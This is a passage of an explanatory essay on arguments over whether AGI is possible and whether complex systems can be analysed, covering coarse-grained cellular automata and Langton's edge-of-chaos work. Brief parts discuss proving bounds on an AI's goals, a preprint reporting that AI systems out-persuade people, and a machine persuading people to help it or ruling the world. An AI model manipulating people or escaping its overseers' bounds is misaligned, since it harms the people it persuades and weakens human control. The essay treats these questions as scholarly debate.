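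Their reply to Rapaport weakened the claim further. They wrote that the restriction lies in the foundations of human mathematical skill, which are almost certainly biological and let people describe only regularities. But the book had defined mathematical impossibility as independent of the shortcomings of human brains. The claim that biology limits what people can work out is weaker, and it would need evidence from psychology.

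Even a true mathematical impossibility may not matter to an engineer. Besides the halting problem, Landgrebe and Smith cite the n-body problem, which has no analytical solution, meaning no formula for the motion of several bodies that attract one another by gravity. Space agencies manage without one by calculating the motion in small steps. Simon cites two NASA missions, DART, which struck an asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample from another. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that the solar system is nearly a logic system and a brain isn't. The dispute is then about how closely people can approximate a brain, which is an empirical question.

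Landgrebe and Smith also rely on a textbook about complex systems that, as Rapaport points out, rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them "algorithmic". They replied that the word refers there to processes in nature, not to programs that a computer could run. That may be a fair reading of the word, but the textbook still describes complex systems as something people can understand.

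### Whether a machine has to emulate a brain

The first premise is open to challenge even if nobody can ever model a brain. The book defines an AGI as a machine that copes with the human world as well as people do, which doesn't require it to work as a brain does. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's observation that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. He uses "simulation" for producing the same results by any method, and "emulation" for reproducing the method as well. He thinks most AI researchers want only the results.

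The evidence on emulation favours Landgrebe and Smith. A reader's review, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), mentions the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all the connections between them but still couldn't model the worm's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith add that the standard neuroscience textbook contains almost no mathematics in its 1,696 pages. The worm is better evidence, since a textbook shows how a subject is taught and not what its equations could achieve. Both examples concern copying a nervous system, so they provide little evidence about machines that work differently.

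Simon distinguishes copying one particular system from making another of the same kind. Meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do, even though they can't predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land. Likewise, engineers may be able to build a mind with human-level intelligence even if they can't copy a particular person's mind, as mind uploading would require.

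Rapaport asked what turbulence, one of the main examples in Landgrebe and Smith's book, has to do with thinking. They answered that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of it, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a similar way. A machine would need to reproduce this turbulence only if the turbulence itself contributes to intelligence, which they have not shown. In any case, physicists rarely need every detail of a system, because coarse-graining often gives them a simpler description that is accurate enough.

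Intelligence may need some kind of complexity, even if not the brain's. Simon replies that computers can already produce it. Patterns in the Game of Life arguably have the seven properties within their simulated world, and neural networks show several of them during training. Landgrebe and Smith rejected this because a logic system can, they say, mimic some of a complex system's output without becoming a complex system itself. But a machine whose output is good enough to cope with the human world meets their definition of AGI, whatever kind of system it is.

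### Whether builders need a predictive model

The second premise can mean that engineers must be able to predict how a machine will behave before they build it. Landgrebe and Smith's replies count against this reading. They told two other critics that manufacturers make and test tyres even though there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow a car by friction. Landgrebe has also compared the design of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its designers tried different arrangements until one worked. He still regards AlphaFold as one of the great achievements of human culture.

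The premise is more plausible if the model is the program itself. Landgrebe and Smith describe every AI system as a set of mathematical models that turn inputs into outputs, and they point out that even a network that learns from data behaves deterministically once trained. On this reading, any program engineers find, including through Loosemore's experiments, will be a logic system, and no logic system can model a complex system adequately.

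This version avoids the problem with tyres and AlphaFold, but it now rests on the claim that no program can behave as intelligently as a person, instead of on what designers can predict. Testing that claim means looking at what programs do.

In an earlier argument, Landgrebe and Smith started from the environment instead of the brain. They argued that people cope with complex systems such as markets and the weather, but that a computer could do so only with adequate models of them, which are impossible. Simon objected that people don't cope that well. They get through hurricanes with flawed approximations, and some of the best of these are computer models. Either coping requires adequate models, in which case people don't cope, or it doesn't, in which case computers may cope too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument was flawed, but said that their book doesn't make it.

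### Conversation and language models

Language is the best test of the book's argument, because Landgrebe and Smith treat mastering it as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. In passages quoted by Rapaport, they argue that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to a conversation as a whole. They expected conversation programs to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) repeats another of their examples, the length of a pause. The right length may depend on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on their social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone.

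One of Landgrebe and Smith's arguments is that nobody can collect the training material for conversation, because after a few exchanges a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy. But a learner doesn't need to see every case. A child who has practised a few hundred sums can add any of the roughly 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers. This example shows that a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a task unlearnable, though it doesn't prove that a machine can learn conversation, which has no rule as simple as addition.

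The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. It also applies the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith regard AI systems as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will.

In their 2024 reply, they had argued in more detail that a language model computes the most likely sequence of symbols to follow its input and understands neither the question nor the answer. They classed ChatGPT as narrow AI despite its range, because it can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material, whereas general intelligence must handle new situations. Their account best fits the first stage of training. Developers usually train a chatbot further to give answers that people prefer, so its replies are not simply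 the most common continuations in its original data.

The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) casts doubt on these claims. It reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The first edition has a chapter section titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". If failure means that such machines can't use language well enough to achieve a difficult aim, the preprint is strong evidence that the prediction was wrong.

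The preprint is also relevant to the argument against the Singularity, which assumes that a machine without general intelligence could not persuade people to help it with highly complex goals. Persuasion itself no longer looks like the obstacle, but the assumption may still be true, because raising a donation is far simpler than organising a long project.

The same results don't show that the systems understand what they write. They also don't bear on the claim about modelling brains, because nobody built the systems by modelling a brain. The comparisons measure average persuasive success, so a system that beats experts can still respond badly to one person in an emergency or misjudge a pause in a spoken conversation.

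The claim about new situations has also weakened. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer wrote in 2023 that machines seemed far from solving the ARC tasks, puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5 per cent on the first set. The puzzles come from a narrow family, so a high score doesn't establish general intelligence, but it is difficult to explain if a model can deal only with what its training material contains.

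Landgrebe and Smith can say that none of this is mastery of language, because mastery requires understanding and a machine has none. No result about behaviour could then refute them, but their conclusion would no longer limit what machines can do, only how people should describe it.

### Whether the conclusion is reassuring

Landgrebe and Smith subtitled their book *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and they tell readers to relax. Ragnar Fjelland, an emeritus professor at the University of Bergen, accepts that AGI is impossible but not that machines will never rule the world. Fjelland worries about what technology does to its users, including a loss of human abilities. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that drivers are losing the skill of reading maps, but said that such effects lay outside their question. Rapaport adds that a machine that can't understand a pun might still rule the world.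 Landgrebe and Smith also answer that computers can never have a will and so can't seek power. That is a separate argument about minds, and the limits of mathematical modelling don't establish it.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that the argument may work better against AI safety than against AI. People often build things they don't understand, so complexity might keep them from proving that intelligent machines are safe without keeping them from building the machines. This use of the argument is more plausible, but it still needs a proof that each kind of guarantee is impossible, since some guarantees are possible even in the Game of Life.

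## The view that nonlinear systems can be analysed at the right level

Defenders of analysis accept that nobody can work out everything a large nonlinear system will do. They argue that a designer rarely needs to, and that the few facts that matter may follow simple laws even if the details don't. The limit on how fast a pattern in the Game of Life can spread is a small example. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued along these lines against Loosemore in 2005. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld had already tested the underlying idea on cellular automata, where anyone can check the result.

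### Measuring a mind without describing its mechanism

Loosemore accused the Bayesians of mistaking a description of good reasoning for the mechanism of a mind. In a message Loosemore quoted in full, Yudkowsky replied by comparing Bayesian theory to the measurement of aerodynamic lift. An engineer needs more than a way to measure lift to build an aeroplane, but is unlikely to succeed without one. In the same way, he used Bayes' rule and expected utility (the value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) to measure how powerful an intelligence is, whatever goes on inside it.

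Carnot's limit on heat engines is a standard of this kind. No engine operating between a boiler at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn more than half (1 − 300/600) of its heat input into work. The limit applies to steam engines, petrol engines and engines not yet invented. When Yudkowsky brought up Carnot engines, Loosemore called the analogy false, saying that Carnot engines belong to the non-complex part of thermodynamics. But the limit holds however turbulent the steam inside a real engine is, and Yudkowsky's analogy depends on that property.

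Yudkowsky also reversed Loosemore's astronomical comparison. In his version, planets move in ellipses, but ellipses take too much computation, so astronomers have to approximate them with Ptolemy's circles upon circles. They still need to know that the true paths are ellipses to judge which approximations are good. Likewise, a real machine can't apply Bayes' rule to everything it knows, but its designer can use the exact theory to choose between methods that need less computation.

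This is a good answer to the charge of confusing a description with a mechanism, but the standard is hard to use. Yudkowsky offered to explain any subtlety of intelligence in terms of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Astronomers can compare a circle with an ellipse at any point, but AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can run it to see how far a real program falls short. Designers can make the comparison only on problems small enough to solve exactly.

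### The demand for a prediction

Yudkowsky wanted the advocates of complexity theory to show that it helps people make "better-than-random guesses about specific observable outcomes". He allowed that he might study the subject one day and be amazed that he had tried to do without it, but his time was limited and people were recommending many other subjects to him. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he similarly argued that if "emergence" means that high-level behaviour arises from the interaction of many low-level parts, the word applies to everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent does not explain it.

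Phil Goetz, another member of the mailing list, had suggested what real predictions might look like. Goetz (2005), in *Re: Terms of debate for Complex Systems Issues*, discussed three:

- The importance of a mind's goals follows a power law, with many minor goals and a few very important ones.
- Above some critical number of possible next actions, a mind's behaviour spreads out over more and more states instead of settling into fewer.
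- Two values of the ratio between exploring new hypotheses and exploiting confirmed ones separate static, dynamic and unstable ways of operating.

Yudkowsky called these the first interesting, falsifiable claims he had heard about complexity and intelligence, and asked whether there were any experiments. Goetz answered that he had just made them up. He had no good reason to expect the power law, and admitted that the claim about actions makes little sense for real organisms, because nobody has defined their possible states well enough.

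Goetz had evidence from simpler systems, such as percolation. Suppose each square of an endless chessboard is black with probability p, and two black squares are connected if they share a side. Below a p of about 0.593, every connected patch is finite, and above it an infinite patch appears. (Goetz gave this figure for squares with eight neighbours, but it applies to squares with four.) This is a sharp and testable law about a very large system. But mathematicians know the number only from computer simulation, because nobody has derived it, so Loosemore could also have used the example.

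Four weeks later Wilson (2005), in *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, complained that nobody had met Yudkowsky's challenge with a real case of complexity theory being useful. The challenge is fair to anyone who recommends the theory as a design tool, but less fair to Loosemore, who was mainly claiming that certain derivations are impossible. Attempting those derivations would be the way to test his claim.

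### Understanding before building

Yudkowsky conceded that people build some technology without knowing what they are doing. But he was trying to build Friendly AI, his name for a machine that reliably acts in people's interests, and he wrote that for this purpose he had given up blind exploration and would understand exactly what he was doing before he did it. This is a rule about what people should build, so it doesn't conflict with Loosemore's claim that experiment is the only way to find an intelligent machine, but if both men were right, nobody should build one.

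Michael Wilson thought people needed to understand a machine well enough to guarantee that its goals would stay within certain bounds. He was speaking for himself and, to a lesser extent, for the Singularity Institute, the organisation behind Yudkowsky's research. He didn't need to predict the machine's thoughts or actions, and agreed that predicting much more than its goals would be impossible. He was happy for all kinds of emergent behaviour to occur within the bounds.

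He thought such a guarantee was probably possible for designs with unlimited computing power, but he didn't know whether any practical design could meet the requirements. He also accepted that people might build an AI through emergence, with enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but he thought this was a very bad idea. So the dispute with Loosemore was partly about whether a system can be complex in most respects and still have one feature that people can analyse.

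### Reduction with nonlinear equations

Critics of analysis often say that it fails on complex systems because it takes them apart and studies the pieces separately. Goetz later answered that these critics assume the analyst must put the pieces back together with linear equations. He argued that reduction also works on nonlinear systems if people use statistics, partial differential equations and iteration (repeatedly calculating the next state from the present one). His examples were models of epidemics and proofs that the training of a neural network will converge.

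The simplest epidemic model shows what he meant. Let s be the share of people who can still catch a disease and i the share who are infectious. New infections occur at the rate β·s·i and recoveries at the rate γ·i, where β and γ are constants. The model is nonlinear because s and i multiply each other, so doubling both makes new infections four times as frequent. The outbreak grows only while β·s is larger than γ. If β is 0.4 a day and γ is 0.2 a day, it can't grow once more than half the population is immune. If everyone is susceptible at the start, running the equations forward in small steps shows that about 80 per cent of people eventually catch the disease.

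The epidemic model gives a threshold and a total without predicting who will fall ill. It assumes that everybody mixes evenly, and the threshold changes if a few people have most of the contacts. Mean-field theory for neural networks and the scaling laws that researchers fit to large trained models are similar attempts to describe averages without tracking individual components.

Loosemore could reply that epidemiologists knew which groups to count because they already understood how infections spread, whereas nobody knows which groups to count in a mind. Goetz conceded that his methods may produce only statistical claims, and thought that absolute certainty exists only in pure mathematics and logic. Statistical claims are enough to make analysis useful for forecasting, but they don't give Wilson the guarantee he wanted.

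### Computational irreducibility and undecidability

The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which a blogger later put to Loosemore, gave a more general reason to doubt that higher-level laws exist. To learn the state of an irreducible system after a million steps, someone must carry out the million steps or do an equivalent amount of work. Wolfram suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that physicists should stop looking for equations they can solve and instead build computer models and watch them.

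Wolfram studied the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and the next colour of a cell depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours. A rule specifies an outcome for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255 by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. He sorted their behaviour into four classes:

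- Class 1 rules reach a steady state.
- Class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns.
- Class 3 rules produce patterns that look random.
- Class 4 rules produce small structures that move and collide in complicated ways.

Wolfram inferred from numerical experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. Proving this is difficult, partly because the definition of irreducibility is loose. It rules out only methods that are drastically faster than the automaton, and computer scientists can't always compare speeds across different kinds of machine. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) therefore used undecidability as a more precise substitute. A question is undecidable if no general procedure can answer every case of it in a finite time.

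Turing's proof about halting explains where undecidability comes from. Suppose a program could always determine whether any given program will halt. We could then write a second program that applies the first one to its own text, then runs forever if the answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the first program can't exist.

Rule 110, a class 4 rule, can run any program, as the Game of Life can, and this limits what anyone can predict about it. We can translate a program into a starting row for rule 110 so that a certain pattern appears if and only if the program halts. A general method for determining whether the pattern will ever appear would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

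Undecidability applies to questions with no time limit. Anyone can find the state of rule 110 after a million steps by running it for a million steps. If a pattern will ever appear, a long enough run will show it, but no run, however long, can confirm that a pattern will never appear.

The proof also depends on carefully prepared starting rows. Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence goes further and holds that almost every process that isn't obviously simple carries out equally sophisticated computations, even from a simple start. In *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, Foundalis objects that the program that makes rule 110 do something useful is extremely intricate, and that a random start has practically no chance of producing the desired computation. His argument is probabilistic, not a proof, and it doesn't show that there are shortcuts for ordinary starting rows.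 But he is right that a theorem about specially built rows isn't evidence about typical ones.

Foundalis proves a result about rule 110 that is useful to defenders of analysis, because it shows that even a universal automaton can have features that are easy to predict from every finite start. When a finite pattern sits on a white background, the white cell just to its left always turns black, so the left edge advances by one cell at every step. The white cell just to its right always stays white, and the last black cell stays black, so the right edge never moves. We can therefore predict, without running the automaton, that the pattern will be exactly a million cells wider after a million steps.

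### How to coarse-grain an automaton

Describing the pattern by its width is a crude form of coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a simpler one. *Prediction* (2010) gives the physical example of the air in an office. Each of its roughly 10²⁵ molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air as a whole still has a pressure and a temperature, which follow simple laws.

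Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether cellular automata also have such laws. They required the simpler description to obey a rule of its own that was exactly right for every starting row. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a number N and divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Work out what happens to a block in N steps. The result depends only on the block itself and the blocks on either side, so a computer can run all 2³ᴺ combinations.
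3. Choose a projection, which gives every possible block a colour. Blocks with the same colour now count as the same.
4. Check that the colours of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's colour N steps later. If they do, the colours follow a rule of their own. If they don't, try another projection or another N.

*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that the check is whether simplifying the starting row and then running the new rule gives the same picture as running the original rule and then simplifying the result.

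Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random and it may be irreducible. A cell becomes black if it and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001 (where 1 is black and 0 is white), and otherwise it becomes white.

The first projection to try groups the cells into blocks of two and colours a block black only if both its cells are black. The blocks 00, 00 and 00 are all white, and the middle block is still 00 after two steps, so it stays white. The blocks 10, 00 and 01 are also all white, but their six cells, 100001, give 1001 in the middle after one step and 11 after two, so the middle block turns black. The projection fails because the same three colours lead to different results.

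Blocks of three cells work if a block is coloured black only when all three cells are black. To see why, suppose that three adjacent cells are black and that the five cells above them at the previous step are a, b, c, d and e. Then abc, bcd and cde must each be 111, 100 or 001.

- If abc is 100, bcd starts with 00 and must be 001. But then cde starts with 01, which isn't allowed.
- If abc is 001, bcd starts with 01, which isn't allowed either.
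- So abc is 111, and d and e must also be black.

Three black cells in a row therefore need five above them, which need seven above them, which need nine. Conversely, nine black cells in a row always leave seven, then five, then three. So a block is black after three steps if and only if it and both its neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

This is rule 128, one of the simplest in the family, under which a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. A black region therefore loses one cell at each end at every step until nothing is left. Suppose a row of rule 146 contains a run of exactly 101 black blocks, or 303 cells. The run will shrink to a single block after 50 coarse steps, which is 150 steps of the original rule, and disappear at the next coarse step. We can work this out without running rule 146 or knowing anything else about the starting row.

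### What Israeli and Goldenfeld found

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. They didn't know whether the failures had a deeper reason, but suspected that they had only lacked the computing power.

The 240 successes are not all alike, as these examples show.

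| Original automaton | Cells per block | Coarse version | What the coarse version tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 3 | Rule 128 | How solid black regions shrink |
| Rule 105 | 2 | Rule 150 | The shape of large plain regions, but not their colour |
| Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic | 2 | A rule with three colours | Empty road, flowing traffic and jams |
| Rule 110 | 6 | A rule with 63 colours | Almost everything |
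| Rule 110 | 5 | Rule 0, which turns every cell white | The absence of one pattern |

Rule 184 has a useful coarse description. Its black cells represent cars that move one place to the right whenever the space ahead is empty. The projection counts the cars in each pair of cells, so someone who only wants to know where the jams are can use the coarse rule and ignore individual cars.

The 63-colour version of rule 110 is a much smaller simplification. A block of six cells has 64 possible states, so the projection merges just two of them. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 states, or about 28 per cent, but the coarse automaton was still as complex as the original. The 240 rules therefore all have some simpler description, but only some of them became easy to predict.

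The difference depends on what information the projection discards. Israeli and Goldenfeld call information irrelevant if it does not affect the automaton's long-run behaviour. In rule 146, for instance, two pairs of six-cell blocks have differences that disappear after a few steps, so a coarse version can merge each pair without losing any lasting information. This coarse version has 62 colours and is as complex as the original.

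Information is relevant if changing it can alter the later course of events. The move from rule 146 to rule 128 discards relevant information. Changing one small detail of a starting row in rule 146 can produce differences that spread without limit, but none of them show up in the coarse description. A complex rule can become a simple one only by discarding details that matter to the original system.

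Rule 110 was the most important test, since it was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be undecidable. They found a predictable coarse version of it. The pattern 01010 can occur in a starting row but rule 110 never produces it, so if we colour that block black and every other block white, the whole row is white after one coarse step and stays white. *Prediction* describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" at the coarse level, and *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* makes much the same claim. Both overstate the result, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call trivial.

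Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for better cases among other universal automata. One, by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, has 14 possible states for each cell and a rule that is only partly specified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by leaving the cell unchanged in every unspecified case. Using blocks of two cells, they found a four-state coarse version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and omits everything else. This is more informative than the result for rule 110, although under the coarse law these structures only stay where they are.

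They also described an automaton in which each cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Anyone who looks only at the digits sees a simple, predictable system. The example is artificial, because the letters never affect the digits, but it proves that a system can be undecidable as a whole and still have a feature that follows its own simple law.

### Why the coarse rules exist

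Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised to succeed so often, because the check in the fourth step imposes far more conditions than there are choices to make. With blocks of two, they could simplify about a third of the elementary rules to two colours. Among random four-colour automata, only about one in 16 million could be simplified in the same way.

They argue that this happens because the rules for blocks are highly repetitive. With blocks of ten cells, the table of outcomes has over a billion entries, but the eight outcomes of the original rule determine all of them. They conjecture that this repetition makes simplification more likely as blocks grow, so that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. They support this with numerical experiments but give no proof. Some of the experiments looked only for patterns that never reappear after the start, as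 in the trivial case of rule 110, though others excluded such simplifications.

The explanation also suggests that the result might not apply to brains or trained neural networks. All the cells of an automaton follow the same short, fixed rule, whereas a brain or trained network has a vast number of connections with different strengths, so describing it takes much longer. Israeli and Goldenfeld limited their conclusion to systems "whose complexity is the outcome of very simple rules". Complex adaptive systems may well have coarse laws too, as the epidemic model suggests, but this argument gives no reason to expect them.

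### What a designer can do with a coarse law

A system that is irreducible at the level of its units can still follow laws at a higher level. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical analysis, arguing that prediction comes in degrees and that irreducibility makes it impossible only by the highest standards of precision. In the logistic map at r = 4, statistics can still be predicted when exact forecasts fail, and in the automata, exact laws can still hold as well.

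Undecidability also limits designers less than it seems to, because it applies only to methods that must work for every case, and designers can choose what to build. A programmer can still write a loop that counts down from ten and be certain that it will stop. Yudkowsky and Wilson needed one design that they could prove safe, even if nobody could determine whether most other designs were safe.

Israeli and Goldenfeld say that their procedure is "not constructive", meaning that it checks whether a proposed simplification gives a coarse law but doesn't produce the simplification. There are 65,534 ways to assign one of two colours to each possible block of four cells, excluding the two that make every block the same colour, and over four billion for blocks of five. They also used a cleverer search, which merges two states and then makes any further mergers the check requires. It will find a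 projection for a given block size if there is one, but they still have to guess the block size, and the tables grow eightfold with each extra cell. Later work, such as *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), has looked for better search methods.

Searching for a law differs from watching a system run, although Loosemore might say that the search is his own remedy of trying things and seeing what works. Once someone has found the projection for rule 146, a computer can confirm it by checking 512 combinations of nine cells. The law then holds for every starting row at all times, which no number of test runs could establish.

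A coarse law may still omit what the designer cares about. In a random starting row of rule 146, half the cells are black, so a given block of three is black with a probability of one in eight. The probability that it is still black falls to one in 512 after one coarse step and one in 32,768 after two. The coarse picture soon turns almost entirely white, while the cells underneath keep changing in a random-looking way. The law is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't help a designer who is concerned with a pattern two cells wide.

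Wilson hoped that a machine's goals would be a coarse feature that people could analyse. By the check in the fourth step, goals don't follow a law of their own if two machines with the same goals today but different memories can be led by those memories to different goals tomorrow. Wilson needed to prove only something weaker, that a machine with acceptable goals never acquires unacceptable ones, whatever else is going on inside it. The proof would still have to cover every possible state of the rest of the machine, and a mind has far too many states to check one by one, as a computer can for rule 146. He would need a design whose structure lets him rule out whole groups of states at once, and he said as much when he proposed to limit how the components could interact.

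Coarse-graining also doesn't answer Loosemore's question about how to work backwards from a desired behaviour to a mechanism. Israeli and Goldenfeld start with a rule and look for the large-scale behaviour it produces. With only 256 rules, a designer who wants black regions to shrink steadily can search their results and find that rule 146 works, but nobody has a similar list for machines that learn.

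## The edge-of-chaos hypothesis in cellular automata and Boolean networks

Most families of cellular automaton rules are far too large to list. If a cell has four possible states and its next state depends on five cells, there are about 10⁶¹⁶ rules. Christopher Langton, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposed using a single number to locate the rules that support computation, which he expected to find near the boundary between order and chaos. His proposal was specific enough to test, whereas Loosemore later applied the phrase "edge of chaos" loosely to the few adaptive systems that neither die nor turn chaotic.

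### Storage, transmission and modification

Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, asked under what conditions a physical system can support computation. Mathematicians had already proved that several automata can run any program, and he noticed that all the proofs rely on three features. Some patterns must be able to store information for as long as it is needed. Signals must be able to carry information any distance. Stored and transmitted information must also be able to meet and modify each other. In the Game of Life, for example, blocks can store information, gliders can carry it, and collisions between them can change it.

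An ordered automaton soon freezes or repeats itself, so it can store information but not transmit it. In a chaotic automaton, every disturbance spreads, but the same activity overwrites stored information. *Complex Systems Methods* (Olbrich, 2008) gives these two limitations as the core of the reasoning behind the edge-of-chaos hypothesis. If both are real, storage and transmission can coexist only between order and chaos.

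Langton connected this middle region with phase transitions, such as the melting of a solid. Close to a critical point, disturbances reach far and can take very long to fade. A general-purpose computer needs similarly far-reaching and long-lasting effects, because nobody can say in advance how long a program will have to store a number or how far a signal will have to travel. He therefore hypothesised that computation may arise spontaneously, and come to dominate a system's behaviour, when the system is at or near a transition between its solid and fluid phases. He thought that life might have begun near such a transition.

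The argument is persuasive that a computer needs these three features, but less persuasive that the place to look for them is near a transition. Engineers give an ordinary computer all three by using some components for memory and others for transmission, without bringing the whole machine close to any transition. Von Neumann did much the same when he gave the cells of his automaton special states for sending messages. Langton could answer that he was asking when computation would arise without a designer. His hypothesis would then be about which kinds of rule are likely to support computation, and testing it requires a way to order the rules.

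### Langton's parameter

A rule table lists every possible neighbourhood and the state that it produces. Langton picked one state and named it quiescent, meaning that a region entirely in that state stays in it. If the table has T entries, of which n lead to the quiescent state, then

λ = (T − n) / T.

λ is the share of entries in the rule table that don't lead to the quiescent state. In rule 110, the neighbourhoods 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000 produce 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0. White (0) is the quiescent state, because 000 produces 0. Five of the eight entries lead to black (1), so λ is 5/8.

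In the Game of Life, a cell and its eight neighbours have 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements. A dead cell comes alive in the 56 arrangements with exactly three live neighbours. A live cell survives in 84 arrangements, 28 with two live neighbours and 56 with three. Life therefore has a λ of 140/512, or about 0.27.

When λ is 0, every cell becomes quiescent after one step. The most varied rule tables contain all the states in equal shares, which gives a λ of 0.5 for two states and 0.75 for four. But very different rules can have the same λ, because it depends only on how many entries lead to each kind of state, not on which neighbourhoods do.

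| Elementary rule | λ | Wolfram's class | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1/8 | 1 | Black regions shrink until they vanish |
| 146 | 3/8 | 3 | Patterns look random |
| 204 | 4/8 | 2 | No cell ever changes |
| 30 | 4/8 | 3 | Patterns look random |
| 110 | 5/8 | 4 | Small structures move and collide |

Rules 204 and 30 have the same λ, yet rule 204 is frozen and rule 30 looks random. Rule 110 has five black entries in its table and rule 146 has three. Swapping black and white turns a table with five black entries into one with three, so these two rules are equally far from the middle of the λ range, although they belong to different classes.

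Langton acknowledged that λ is only roughly correlated with behaviour in small tables like these, so he studied automata with at least four states and five cells in each neighbourhood, whose tables have at least 1,024 entries. He also required that a row of cells all in the same state stay unchanged, a condition rule 110 fails because 111 produces 0. The value of 5/8 for rule 110 illustrates how to calculate λ, but it is not evidence for or against his hypothesis.

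### What happened as λ rose

In one demonstration, Langton used a ring of 128 cells with four possible states each. He began with a rule table in which every entry led to the quiescent state, except those his conditions fixed, and raised λ in small steps by replacing a few entries at random. At each value of λ, he started the ring from a random pattern and measured how long it took to settle.

At low values of λ, all activity died within about five steps. At about 0.20, the ring took seven to ten steps to settle, and some repeating structures lasted forever. The settling time rose to about 60 steps at 0.40 and almost 1,000 at 0.45, where some structures also drifted sideways as they repeated. Beyond the transition region, the automata soon fell into patterns that looked random.

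Averaged over many rules, the behaviour went from fixed patterns (Wolfram's class 1) to repeating ones (class 2), then to complicated, long-lived ones (class 4), and finally to apparent randomness (class 3). Wolfram had already compared class 4 to systems with very long settling times. Langton proposed that the class exists because it lies at the boundary between classes 2 and 3. He compared the long settling times to the halting problem, since a person watching such an automaton can't tell in general whether it will ever settle.

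Wolfram went further and suggested that every class 4 rule can run any program. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield explain in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993) that nobody can verify this as it stands, because Wolfram never defined the class precisely and it is hard to prove that even one particular rule can run any program.

Langton measured the settling time, the variety of states that a cell passes through, and how much can be learned about one cell's state from another's. All three were correlated with λ, but their averages did not show the abrupt change expected at a true phase transition. At intermediate values of λ, individual rules also differed greatly from the average. Olbrich concludes that Langton used "phase transition" only as a metaphor, and adds that, unlike temperatures, the rules of an automaton don't form a continuous range.

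The evidence for a sharp transition is better in a special case. Langton and William Wootters found that the transition narrows as the number of states per cell grows, and that one class of two-dimensional automata with infinitely many states and random updates has a sharp transition at a λ of about 0.27. Life has about the same λ, but the match proves little because Life has two states and no randomness.

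### Packard's experiment

Langton's survey related λ to how automata behave, but he did not measure whether they could do anything useful. The physicist Norman Packard tried to find out in 1988. He was able to use λ before the 1990 paper because Langton had introduced it in 1986, as Ackley recounts in *Life and Computation*.

Packard chose a task in which the automaton starts from a row of ones and zeros, and every cell should eventually take the value that was in the majority at the start. Each cell's next state depends on seven cells: itself and three neighbours on each side.

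A rule acts on only seven cells at a time, so it can't count the whole row directly. Having each cell adopt the majority colour among itself and its neighbours doesn't work. With one neighbour on each side, for example, any two adjacent cells of the same colour keep each other that colour forever, so the row freezes into stripes. A successful rule has to carry information over long distances and combine it, which is what Langton thought happened at the edge of chaos.

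Seven cells have 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Packard searched them with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. He wrote each rule as a string of 128 ones and zeros, tested a population of rules on random starting rows, and discarded the worst. To replace them, he cut pairs of surviving strings at the same place, exchanged the pieces, and flipped a few digits at random. He repeated this for 100 generations.

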